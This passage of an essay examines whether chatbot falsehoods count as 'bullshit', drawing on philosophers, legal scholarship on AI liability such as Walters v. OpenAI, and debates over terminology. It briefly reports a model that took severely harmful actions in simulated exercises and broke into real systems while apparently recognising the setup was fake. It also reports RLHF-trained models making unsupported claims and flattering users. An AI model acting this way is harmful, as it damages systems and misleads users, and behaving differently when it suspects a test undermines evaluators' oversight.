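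These incidents are also hard to reproduce safely. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In all these runs the model appeared to believe, correctly, that the situation was at least partly fake. An actor who correctly believes that his pistol holds blanks isn't reckless when he fires it, so these rates don't measure how often the models would knowingly take a real risk.

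### A robot called Jarvis

Courts rely on jurors to judge states of mind, so it matters how ordinary people would judge a machine. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested this with a short story in which Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Some participants read that Jarvis was an employee, others a subcontracting company, and others a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions.

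The story varied in two other ways. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. There were 12 versions in all, and each of the 513 participants, all in the United States, read one. They rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

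The table shows how strongly each factor affected the moral ratings, measured by partial eta squared. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for after setting aside the effects of the others.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Whether Jarvis knew | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Whether people fell ill | 0.018 | 0.002 |

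What Jarvis knew affected participants' judgments far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, a person or a company. Participants attributed about as much knowledge to the robot as to the person and the company. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might mean this only loosely, so they also offered "knew" in quotation marks, "had information" and "was aware" as alternatives. Participants were no more likely to choose these weaker wordings for the robot than for the human. They did not generally think that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water in any of the three cases.

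The robot did differ in one respect. People blamed it less when the pollution caused illness than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a human who is really responsible once somebody has suffered, though they leave the explanation open.

The experiment is weaker evidence about awareness than it first appears. Half the participants had read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so when they agreed that the robot knew, they may just have been accepting the story. Each version also had only about 43 participants, so the study could have missed small differences. It was also about an imaginary robot and took place before ChatGPT existed.

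The story does come close to recklessness, since Jarvis knows about the pollution but whether anyone falls ill depends on the weather. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, also from 2021, Kneer and Stuart asked about recklessness directly, using a similar story. People were willing to call an AI system reckless, and more so when the story gave it greater cognitive abilities. This shows that people find it natural to call machines reckless, though they could be mistaken.

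### Risky agents without intentions

A court can often avoid deciding what a machine was aware of. Ayres and Balkin (2024) note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many laws make liability depend on a state of mind. If AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, people could escape liability by getting a program to do what would otherwise be unlawful. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, under which courts compare conduct with what the law requires, regardless of what anyone was thinking.

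The law already does this in several ways. It may presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions. It may require reasonable care regardless of what a person noticed, or hold someone liable for harm even if he took every precaution. In some places, a dog owner can be liable for a bite regardless of what the dog intended or whether the owner foresaw it.

Ayres and Balkin call AI programs agents, but they say the "real parties in interest" are the people who design, deploy and use them, so a program would not itself stand trial. Holding a program to an objective standard means requiring those people to design, train and use it in ways that reduce the risks it creates.

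In defamation law, they would drop the requirement to prove actual malice. That requirement exists so that people can discuss public affairs without fear of being sued, and a program has no such fear. They think a chatbot that falsely accuses someone of a crime is more like a badly designed product that injures a customer than like a reckless journalist. But the company behind the chatbot may respond to the threat of lawsuits by making it refuse to discuss anyone in public life, even when users want accurate information about politicians.

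An objective standard such as negligence usually covers only harms that a reasonable person could have foreseen, so a developer may say that nobody could have predicted exactly how its system caused an injury. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that this defence misplaces responsibility. Whether a harm was foreseeable may depend on how broadly we describe it. Few people could have predicted each step that Mythos 5 took, but it is easier to foresee that a model trained to attack computers might attack the wrong one if somebody leaves it connected to the internet.

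Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer to keep intention in the law. They cite experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when courts should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They don't think this requires making the system a legal person. Their approach and Ayres and Balkin's could hold the same defendant liable, since a court that treated an agent's conduct as intentional would still have to decide which person or company was responsible for it. But Gervais and Nay's approach requires evidence about how the system pursued its goal, while an objective standard can often be applied without such evidence.

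### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the foundation accused the radio host Mark Walters of defrauding it and embezzling from it. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters was not a party to the lawsuit and nobody had accused him of either. He sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

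Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, on three independent grounds that Tedone sets out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026). First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters. According to the ABA Journal, the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. Second, Walters had failed to prove that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he had failed to prove that he was entitled to damages. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) notes that he admitted the output had done him no harm.

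The ruling on fault concerned OpenAI's conduct and state of mind, not ChatGPT's. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it knew that ChatGPT made mistakes. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the judge's reply that a publisher isn't negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". Otherwise OpenAI would be strictly liable for every error, however much care it took.

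Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, says he could not, because nothing showed that the company knew this user might get a false answer or was reckless about that risk. The firm is describing its own victory, but its summary shows that the lawyers looked for recklessness in the company, and nobody had to establish whether ChatGPT doubted the accusation.

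Any public figure would struggle to prove actual malice in such a case. Under *St. Amant*, the publisher must have had serious doubts about the particular story. People at OpenAI knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, but presumably none of them had heard what it told the journalist about Walters. As long as courts look only at the state of mind of the company's staff, a chatbot's invention will rarely involve actual malice the first time it appears.

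Ayres and Balkin's approach would remove that obstacle, but it might not have helped Walters, because he also lost on negligence, which is already an objective standard. Gibson Dunn attributes that loss to OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations and its warnings to users. A different plaintiff might have shown that a cheap precaution would have prevented the error. The ruling also has limited value as precedent, because it comes from a trial court and any one of its three grounds was enough to decide the case.

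If a company's staff learn from a complaint that a particular statement is false and let their chatbot repeat it, it is much easier to argue that they disregarded the truth. Walters never asked OpenAI to correct the output, which under Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages. In April 2025 the American activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta, alleging that its chatbot had continued to make false claims about him after he reported them. Meta settled that August, so no court ruled on whether it had disregarded the truth. Starbuck sued Google over similar claims in October.

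In another 2025 case, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google, alleging that an AI-generated search summary had falsely described the company as the target of a government lawsuit. If a court treats such a company as a private figure, the company may need to prove only negligence, which doesn't require showing that anyone doubted the statement.

After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, Rep. Greg Casar of Texas also asked, in a letter published by his office, whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it that this could happen. If someone had, and Anthropic ran the exercises anyway without good reason, the company could have been reckless even if none of its models was.

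## How should outputs be described and evaluated if the state of mind is in doubt?

A student who asks a chatbot for sources and receives five titles can't easily find out whether it cared if they were real, but she can look them up. Courts sometimes judge conduct without asking what anyone was thinking. Several philosophers have proposed a similar, output-based account of bullshit, which identifies it by examining the statement instead of the speaker. Frankfurt's account is process-based, because it defines bullshit by how someone came to make a statement.

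### Honest authors of nonsense

*Deeper into Bullshit*, G. A. Cohen's 2002 reply to Frankfurt, distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. It draws on the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the noun as "nonsense, rubbish" and as "trivial or insincere talk or writing". Insincerity depends on the speaker's state of mind, but a text can be nonsense regardless of who produced it or why. Cohen thinks Frankfurt described only the insincere kind.

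Cohen was mainly interested in academic prose that nobody can clarify without producing something that no longer looks like a version of the original. He quotes a sentence by the French philosopher Étienne Balibar as a perfect example, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. A reader can test for this defect by adding or removing a "not". If the sentence seems just as plausible as before, the reader hasn't grasped what it claims.

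Few of a chatbot's factual mistakes would fail this test. "Kalai was born on 3 July" is clear, and adding "not" turns it into a different claim, which is true. Cohen allows that other defects can make a text bullshit, including arguments that ignore the evidence and speculation that nobody could check. His example of such speculation is that people spend much more time thinking about sex now than they did a hundred years ago.

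Prospect reports that Frankfurt replied that Cohen had refused to define "clear" and so was "hoist by [his] own petard". That is a little harsh, since people can often recognise an unclear sentence without defining clarity. But anyone who judges statements by their quality needs to explain what makes a statement good.

Cohen judges the text because he thinks we should "criticize the product, which is visible, and not the process, which is not". He also doesn't want to accuse innocent people of not caring about truth. Developers can see some of the process inside a language model, but users normally see only the answer.

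### Sardines in oil

Cova (2024), in *What's Wrong with Bullshit*, argues that Frankfurt's account also fails on everyday examples. In a French cartoon, a man in a restaurant orders the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and gets sardines in oil. The name is bullshit, but whoever wrote the menu wasn't indifferent to the truth. Experienced diners can guess roughly what such a name means, and the writer would never have given it to a plate of venison. Someone who spent two months typing survey results into a spreadsheet might claim on his CV to have been responsible for "data management, integration and integrity". He isn't indifferent to the truth either, because he chooses his words so that nobody can catch him in a lie.

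Cova thinks that what these examples have in common is that they seem impressive until somebody looks closely. On his definition, a claim is bullshit if

- it is presented as an interesting contribution to some inquiry, or looks like one at first sight; and
- a minimally competent inquirer who inspected it more closely would find it much less interesting.

A contribution is interesting if it answers a question that matters to the people asking, in a way that surprises them or helps them understand something. A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms involved, can spot obvious fallacies and knows what most people around her know. She inspects a claim by asking what it really means and looking up whatever is easy to find. Cova uses her as the standard so that honest science, such as a bold hypothesis that takes a colleague years of work to refute, doesn't count as bullshit.

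One of Cova's arguments concerns statements produced without a speaker. Psychologists who study bullshit have used sentences from programs such as the New Age Bullshit Generator, which strings together impressive words at random. People readily call these sentences bullshit, which is hard to explain on a process-based account because the program has no attitude to truth. Cova notes that the same applies to text from language models. An output-based account avoids the earlier dispute over whether lacking an attitude amounts to indifference.

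Cova's definition doesn't cover every false answer. A cheating husband who claims he had lunch with Bob from Accounting is lying, but Cova doesn't count this as bullshit because the claim doesn't purport to be important or interesting. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing day for a museum, its answer also seems too ordinary to be bullshit in Cova's sense, even if it causes the visitor a lot of trouble.

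### An invented reading list and a useful report

Gunkel and Coghlan brought the output-based approach to language models in 2025. They object that Hicks, Humphries and Slater anthropomorphise the models, and Wyatt sets out two further reasons they give for the approach. First, models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading and doesn't explain why some of their answers are bullshit. Flaws in the answers, such as falsity, exaggeration and "pseudo-profundity", explain this directly. Second, Gunkel and Coghlan want a selective account, one that counts only some of a model's outputs as bullshit.

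Wyatt illustrates this with two cases. In the first, he asks ChatGPT for five articles on deflationary theories of truth from the last ten years. It supplies a list, but he searches for the articles and finds that none exists. In the second, he gives Claude a draft of his own article and asks it to respond like a hard-headed referee for the philosophy journal *Mind*. Claude points out serious flaws he hadn't noticed, and he improves the article. Hicks, Humphries and Slater's view implies that both answers are bullshit, but Wyatt thinks people would ordinarily call only the first one bullshit.

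Gunkel and Coghlan don't develop a detailed definition, so Wyatt simplifies Cova's:

An assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

In the first case, Wyatt wants to find articles, and a list of articles that don't exist doesn't help him find any. In the second, he wants to find ways to improve his draft, and Claude's report gives him some. We can reach these verdicts without knowing anything about either system's state of mind, as long as "assertion" can mean a sentence that serves as an answer. Without that looser meaning, Fisher's doubt about whether chatbots say anything would apply here too.

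Some answers are mixed. If two of the five articles had been real, the list as a whole would have furthered Wyatt's aim, so it wouldn't count as bullshit under his definition. It seems better to apply the definition to each title separately, so that only the three invented titles are bullshit. This is harder to do with a referee report, because a mistaken objection may still help an author by leading him to rewrite a confusing paragraph.

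The requirement to further *none* of the aims is also very strict. Wyatt says that the menu's description of the sardines doesn't help a diner decide what to order, but "Prince of the Seas" at least suggests seafood, which is useful to someone who can't stand fish. If even that little help counts as furthering an aim, the menu isn't bullshit under the definition, even though it was the example that motivated the definition.

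In other cases, the definition seems too broad. Suppose a careful librarian tells a visitor that the museum closes on Mondays because the museum's outdated leaflet says so. If her answer furthers none of the visitor's aims, it is bullshit under this definition, but most people would call it a mistake. Cova's definition avoids this result because it applies only to claims that seem more interesting than they are. Wyatt's simpler version drops that restriction, so almost any useless claim counts as bullshit.

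*Defining bullshit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the word is too imprecise for serious analysis. It proposes instead to classify communication by whether it makes an audience's beliefs more or less accurate. The invented reading list would then count as harmful if Wyatt had believed it, but not for a reader who didn't trust it. This method measures the damage an answer does to particular people, so the result depends on them as well as on the answer.

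### A lucky birthday

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday. Suppose it had guessed a fourth time and happened to be right. Someone who wanted to send him a card would have got the correct date, so on Wyatt's definition the answer isn't bullshit. Cohen accepts this kind of result. He says that when a speaker who is indifferent to the truth happens to say something true, it can't be bullshit in the sense that interests him.

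Still, something was wrong with the answer, since the user had no good reason to rely on it. Cova might reply with the case of John, who believes whatever he hears in television documentaries. John is spouting bullshit if he repeats a documentary's claim that homeopathy cures cancer, but not if he watches a better documentary and repeats that homeopathy doesn't work, although he has been no more careful. Cova points out that most people accept and pass on claims this way, so if carelessness were enough to make a claim bullshit, most of what people say would be bullshit.

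This reply works less well for the birthday example. John got his true claim from a programme that was presumably based on evidence, whereas DeepSeek's fourth date would have been right by chance. An account based only on the final statement can't distinguish the two cases.

Wyatt can do better, because he also defines bullshitting. Cova says people bullshit when they care more about the impression they make than about the claims they get others to accept, and are aware that they have no good reason to think the impression is warranted. Wyatt replaces this definition for language models, since it would commit him to saying that they can be concerned about and aware of things. He says instead that anything is bullshitting while it carries out a "bullshit-conducive" process, which is one that produces bullshit more often than not. One of his examples is speculating about matters one knows little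 or nothing about.

If DeepSeek picks a date at random, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so it is bullshitting even when it gets the date right. This lets us criticise the lucky answer without assuming anything about a mind, and it gives the user a reason to complain.

However, the result depends on how we describe the process. OpenAI's o4-mini got most of its answers wrong on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts. It was bullshitting if the process is "answering obscure factual questions", but presumably not if the process is "answering questions", because most of what people ask is easier.

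The threshold of one half also stays the same whatever the stakes. By that standard, a chatbot that was wrong about 40% of drug doses wouldn't be bullshitting, while one that was wrong about 60% of film trivia would be. We could adapt Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, in which a bigger penalty for mistakes raises the threshold for answering. Wyatt's threshold corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, equal to the reward for a right answer. For drug doses, we might set the penalty at 9 points or higher, so that a process would have to be right more than 90% of the time to avoid criticism. Wyatt doesn't suggest this, but it fits his idea that bullshit depends on the aims of the inquiry.

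The table shows how the three accounts treat different answers from a chatbot.

| Answer | Hicks, Humphries and Slater | Cova | Wyatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five invented articles | Bullshit | Bullshit, since a quick search exposes them | Bullshit |
| A useful referee report | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit |
| A museum's old closing day | Bullshit | Probably too ordinary to be bullshit | Bullshit, if it doesn't help the visitor at all |
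| A birthday guessed correctly | Bullshit | Not bullshit | Not bullshit, but the chatbot was bullshitting |

### Which answers to distrust

Wyatt had already searched for the articles by the time he knew the reading list was bullshit. A user would rather know in advance which answers need checking.

Wyatt lists features that make an assertion more likely to be bullshit. A reader can notice some of them, such as vagueness, ambiguity and triviality, from the text alone. But she can't tell that way whether an answer is inaccurate or completely invented, because an invented title looks like a real one. Software that examines only the text has the same limitation. *The BS-Meter* (2024) describes one such detector, built in response to generated text that people call "slop" or "bullshit". A detector of sloppy language may well catch empty prose, but it would have to check a library catalogue to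 find out whether a neatly formatted reference exists.

Knowing how developers trained a model would help more. Wyatt imagines someone asking a model when Sally Hemings, an enslaved woman in Thomas Jefferson's household, was born. If the model has learned only from medical articles published between 2000 and 2025, and its developers trained it to answer every question, it is disposed to produce bullshit about her. It would not be if it had learned from a large collection of texts on early American history and been trained to answer only when it has the relevant information. So Wyatt calls a model a bullshitter only relative to a context. Users rarely know what a model learned from, but they can often guess which subjects people have written a lot about. They have more reason to trust a chatbot on the capital of France than on a private person's birthday.

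Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, recommends considering what the user can check. He thinks that language models bullshit all the time, but that people can still learn from bullshit about anything within their "epistemic reach", meaning anything they could find out for themselves with enough effort. Suppose that, to hide his boredom in a gallery, he remarks that the village behind Monet's haystacks shows both stasis and change. His companion looks at the painting and comes to agree. When he admits that he was bullshitting, she loses nothing, because she now believes it on the basis of what she saw. Likewise, a programmer can run a model's code, and a reader can think through its moral argument.

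This advice works whether or not models have minds. It also deals with outputs that are true only by luck, since the user ends up with her own evidence. But it works better for code than for arguments. Landes recalls that moral advice from GPT-4o was so incisive that he exclaimed "oh" and stopped feeling uncertain about the dilemma. He may have seen that the advice was right, but a persuasive bad argument could have felt the same. Checking is also easier for some users than others. A traveller at the airport can look up an embassy's rules on her phone, but some people turn to a chatbot because they lack the time or means to check, like a patient who would have to run a clinical trial.

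Landes also thinks we can't infer the truth from bullshit the way we can from a lie. If a friend always exaggerates his insomnia and claims to have slept three hours, we can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea and just picks a low number, we learn nothing about how long he slept.

Chatbots can fall between these two cases. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, a product was equally likely to be listed as having a feature, listed as lacking it, or listed with no mention of it. We can calculate from their figures that, before RLHF, the list supported about 73% of Llama-3-8b's claims that a product had the feature. After RLHF, it supported only about 39%, not much better than the 33% a customer would expect without asking. But when the model didn't claim the feature, the product was listed as having it only about 4% of the time. A customer who knew how the model behaved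 could therefore learn a good deal from the rare occasions when it didn't claim the feature.

### Five words for a false answer

People also disagree about what to call a chatbot's false statements. In ordinary use, some common words suggest what caused the mistake or who is to blame for it, while others do not.

| Word | Cause it suggests | Remedy it suggests | Who seems to be at fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
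| Hallucination | A normally reliable way of perceiving the world has gone wrong | Give the system better information | Nobody, as with an illness |
| Confabulation | The system has filled a gap in its memory without meaning to deceive | Supply the missing facts, or train the system to leave gaps | Nobody |
| Fabrication | Something made the answer up | Check that sources and events exist | Whoever made it up |
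| Bullshit, as a process | The speaker doesn't care about truth | Change what the system is trying to do | The speaker, or the people who built or used it |
| Bullshit, as an output | None in particular | Discard the answer and test for others like it | Nobody in particular |
| Error | None in particular | Find the cause first | Nobody until the cause is known |

In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater explain why they think "hallucination" is a bad metaphor. Their example is Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating in front of him. He is using his eyes in the normal way, and they usually serve him well, but this time something has gone wrong. ChatGPT, they say, was never trying to represent the world. It produces text that sounds human, and it does this in the same way whether it is right or wrong. They object to "confabulation" for a similar reason, because the word implies that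 a chatbot does something unusual only when it gets an answer wrong.

They are right that a false answer needn't involve a special process, and Kalai and colleagues' account of why pre-training leads to errors doesn't require one. But the same process can produce both right and wrong answers. Optical illusions come from the ordinary workings of human vision, and we still say that people misjudge the length of the lines. And if every answer is bullshit, an engineer who wants to count the false ones will need another word for them.

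Engineers also define "hallucination" more narrowly than the metaphor suggests. In a passage that Wyatt quotes, OpenAI uses it for cases in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". This definition doesn't involve perception or how the answer was produced. Engineers can use the word without taking the metaphor literally, as they do with "bug". But members of the public, whom Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry about most, may know the metaphor and not the definition.

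"Fabrication" is the best term for the reading list if it means only that the five articles don't exist. But people who fabricate evidence do so deliberately, so the word can suggest an intention that nobody has shown. "Error" is the safest of the five terms and also the least informative, because readers can't tell from it whether a chatbot repeated an old closing day or invented a museum. Describing the defect is often more useful, for example by writing that none of the five articles exists and that the chatbot didn't search for them.

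### Does "bullshit" predict better?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater claim that calling chatbot outputs "bullshit" avoids a bad metaphor and also helps us predict chatbots' behavior better than calling them "hallucinations" does. People who think a chatbot hallucinates will try to fix its inputs, which they argue has had limited success. If we think it bullshits, we will expect it to make something up whenever that sounds right.

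The shopping experiment supports them on one point. Llama-3-8b had been given an accurate list when it made its false claims, so bad information wasn't the problem. A developer who thought the model was hallucinating might have given it a better list, which wouldn't have helped. The problem lay in what training had rewarded, which the developer might have checked if they had thought the model was bullshitting.

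In other cases, better information helps. A coding agent that is shown a failed test can correct the program, and a chatbot that finds a museum's current opening hours can give them to the visitor. In 2024, Hicks, Humphries and Slater could point to chatbots that kept making mistakes after developers connected them to search engines and mathematical software. Those failures showed that better information isn't always enough, but they didn't show that developers are wrong to try to supply it.

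Calling outputs "bullshit" also doesn't help us predict which answers will be false. If ChatGPT is bullshitting both when it names the capital of France and when it gives an obscure birthday, the label can't explain why it is nearly always right about the first and often wrong about the second. Kalai and colleagues' theory explains the difference by linking errors to how rarely the training text mentions a fact. Their account of how tests reward guessing also predicts that models will answer less often when mistakes are penalized more heavily, and the four models they tested did so. The view that models say whatever sounds convincing gives no particular reason to expect that result.

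Calling a model's outputs "bullshit" is a better guide to its behavior than calling them "hallucinations" when training has rewarded answers that please people, but a worse one when the model lacks the facts. Hicks told Fast Company that thinking of models as bullshitters helps consumers and regulators understand why the models often get things wrong. In the case of the invented birthday, though, a regulator would benefit more from knowing that the test gave no credit for "I don't know".

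### Who gets the blame

In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater give three reasons why the choice of word matters. First, misleading words give people a false idea of how the technology works. Second, a word from human psychology encourages people to treat a program as a person. They mention the ELIZA effect, which is people's tendency to see human qualities in computer programs and is named after a 1960s chatbot, and the Google employee who came to believe that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Third, attributing agency to a program may shift the blame away from its programmers and users, which would be especially serious in health care.

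These worries seem reasonable, but "bullshit" isn't obviously better than "hallucination" on the last two. "ChatGPT hallucinated the cases" and "ChatGPT bullshitted about the cases" both present ChatGPT as the one that acted. The second may make it sound more like a person, since people can usually avoid bullshitting but not hallucinating. A lawyer who has filed invented cases might be glad to call the chatbot a bullshitter, because that suggests someone else misled him.

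"Bullshit machine", which the three authors also use, is better in this respect because machines have makers. Cohen's sense of "bullshit" avoids the problem altogether. Someone who calls a reading list bullshit is criticising the list, which leaves open who is responsible for it. That might be the company that released the chatbot, the person who relied on it without checking, or both. In *Walters*, the judge decided whether OpenAI was at fault without needing any of these words.

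The philosopher Jimmy Licon holds that human bullshit is part of the reason language models produce bullshit. It could contribute in at least two ways. Training text includes plenty of advertising copy, padded essays and confident guesswork, and a model that predicts such text well can also produce it. People also reward bullshit when they prefer a polished answer to an admission of ignorance. If Licon is right, calling ChatGPT the bullshitter leaves out some of the people whose writing and preferences shaped it. But human bullshit can't be the whole explanation, because Kalai and colleagues' theorem predicts errors even when the training text contains none.

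Tigard's *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm* (2025) offers a short guide to when we should call bullshit on an AI system. He says we need to understand how language models work and what they produce, and be able to recognise bullshit. He thinks recent writers have concluded too quickly that models are bullshitting. According to a summary on a blog for psychologists, he distinguishes outputs that resemble bullshit from a bullshitter with intentions and aims, which a model lacks. The summary adds that if people benefit from using a chatbot and nobody is harmed, there may be no need to stop them. This fits Wyatt's two cases, since nobody would want to take the referee report away from him. It is harder to apply when the harm comes later, as it did for lawyers who were pleased with their research before a judge read it.

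### The word in the classroom

Routledge, who teaches political theory at Liverpool, thinks the word does harm in universities. He reports that Hicks, Humphries and Slater hoped it would discourage students from using ChatGPT, but he thinks it mainly encourages two groups of academics. Prohibitionists want to ban AI from assessed work and catch students who use it. Diversionists want to set tasks AI can't do, or go back to supervised exams. Routledge expects bans to fail and AI-proof tasks to become obsolete, and he thinks a return to exams would bring back rote learning and anxiety.

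Routledge supports a third approach, which he calls critical inclusion. Under it, teachers let students use AI, for instance as a tutor or debating partner, and train them to question what it produces. He argues in the abstract of his journal article that talk of bullshit undermines this kind of harm reduction and hides opportunities in the technology.

He cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates said they had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. He also cites a study in which researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated coursework; 94% of it went undetected, and it earned marks about half a degree class above the average student's. These findings are good reasons to doubt that a ban would work, but they aren't evidence that the word "bullshit" makes teaching worse, because neither study compared classes that used the word with classes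 that didn't.

The word "bullshit" also seems compatible with the approach Routledge recommends. A teacher could ask students to find the invented articles in a chatbot's reading list, and calling the exercise a bullshit hunt might get their attention. Landes believes that models bullshit constantly but still recommends using them for things that people can check. Routledge has a stronger case against the claim that *every* answer is bullshit, because a student who believes that has no reason to learn to tell good answers from bad ones.

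He would prefer narrower words, and suggests "botsplaining" for explanations that sound confident but have no basis, and "botlicking" for flattery. These distinctions can help a student decide how to respond. She can ask for evidence when a chatbot botsplains. If she suspects botlicking, she can ask the question again without revealing which answer she wants.

In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater cite no experiment showing that "hallucination" shifts blame or that "bullshit" makes people more careful, and Routledge's article cites none showing the opposite. Researchers could test both claims fairly cheaply by showing people the same false answer, describing it to some as a hallucination, to others as bullshit and to the rest as an error, and asking who was responsible. They could then show each person several more answers, some true and some false, and ask which ones they would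 check. A word that led people to check all the answers more often would have made them warier, but it would be more useful if they checked the false answers more often and left the true ones alone.
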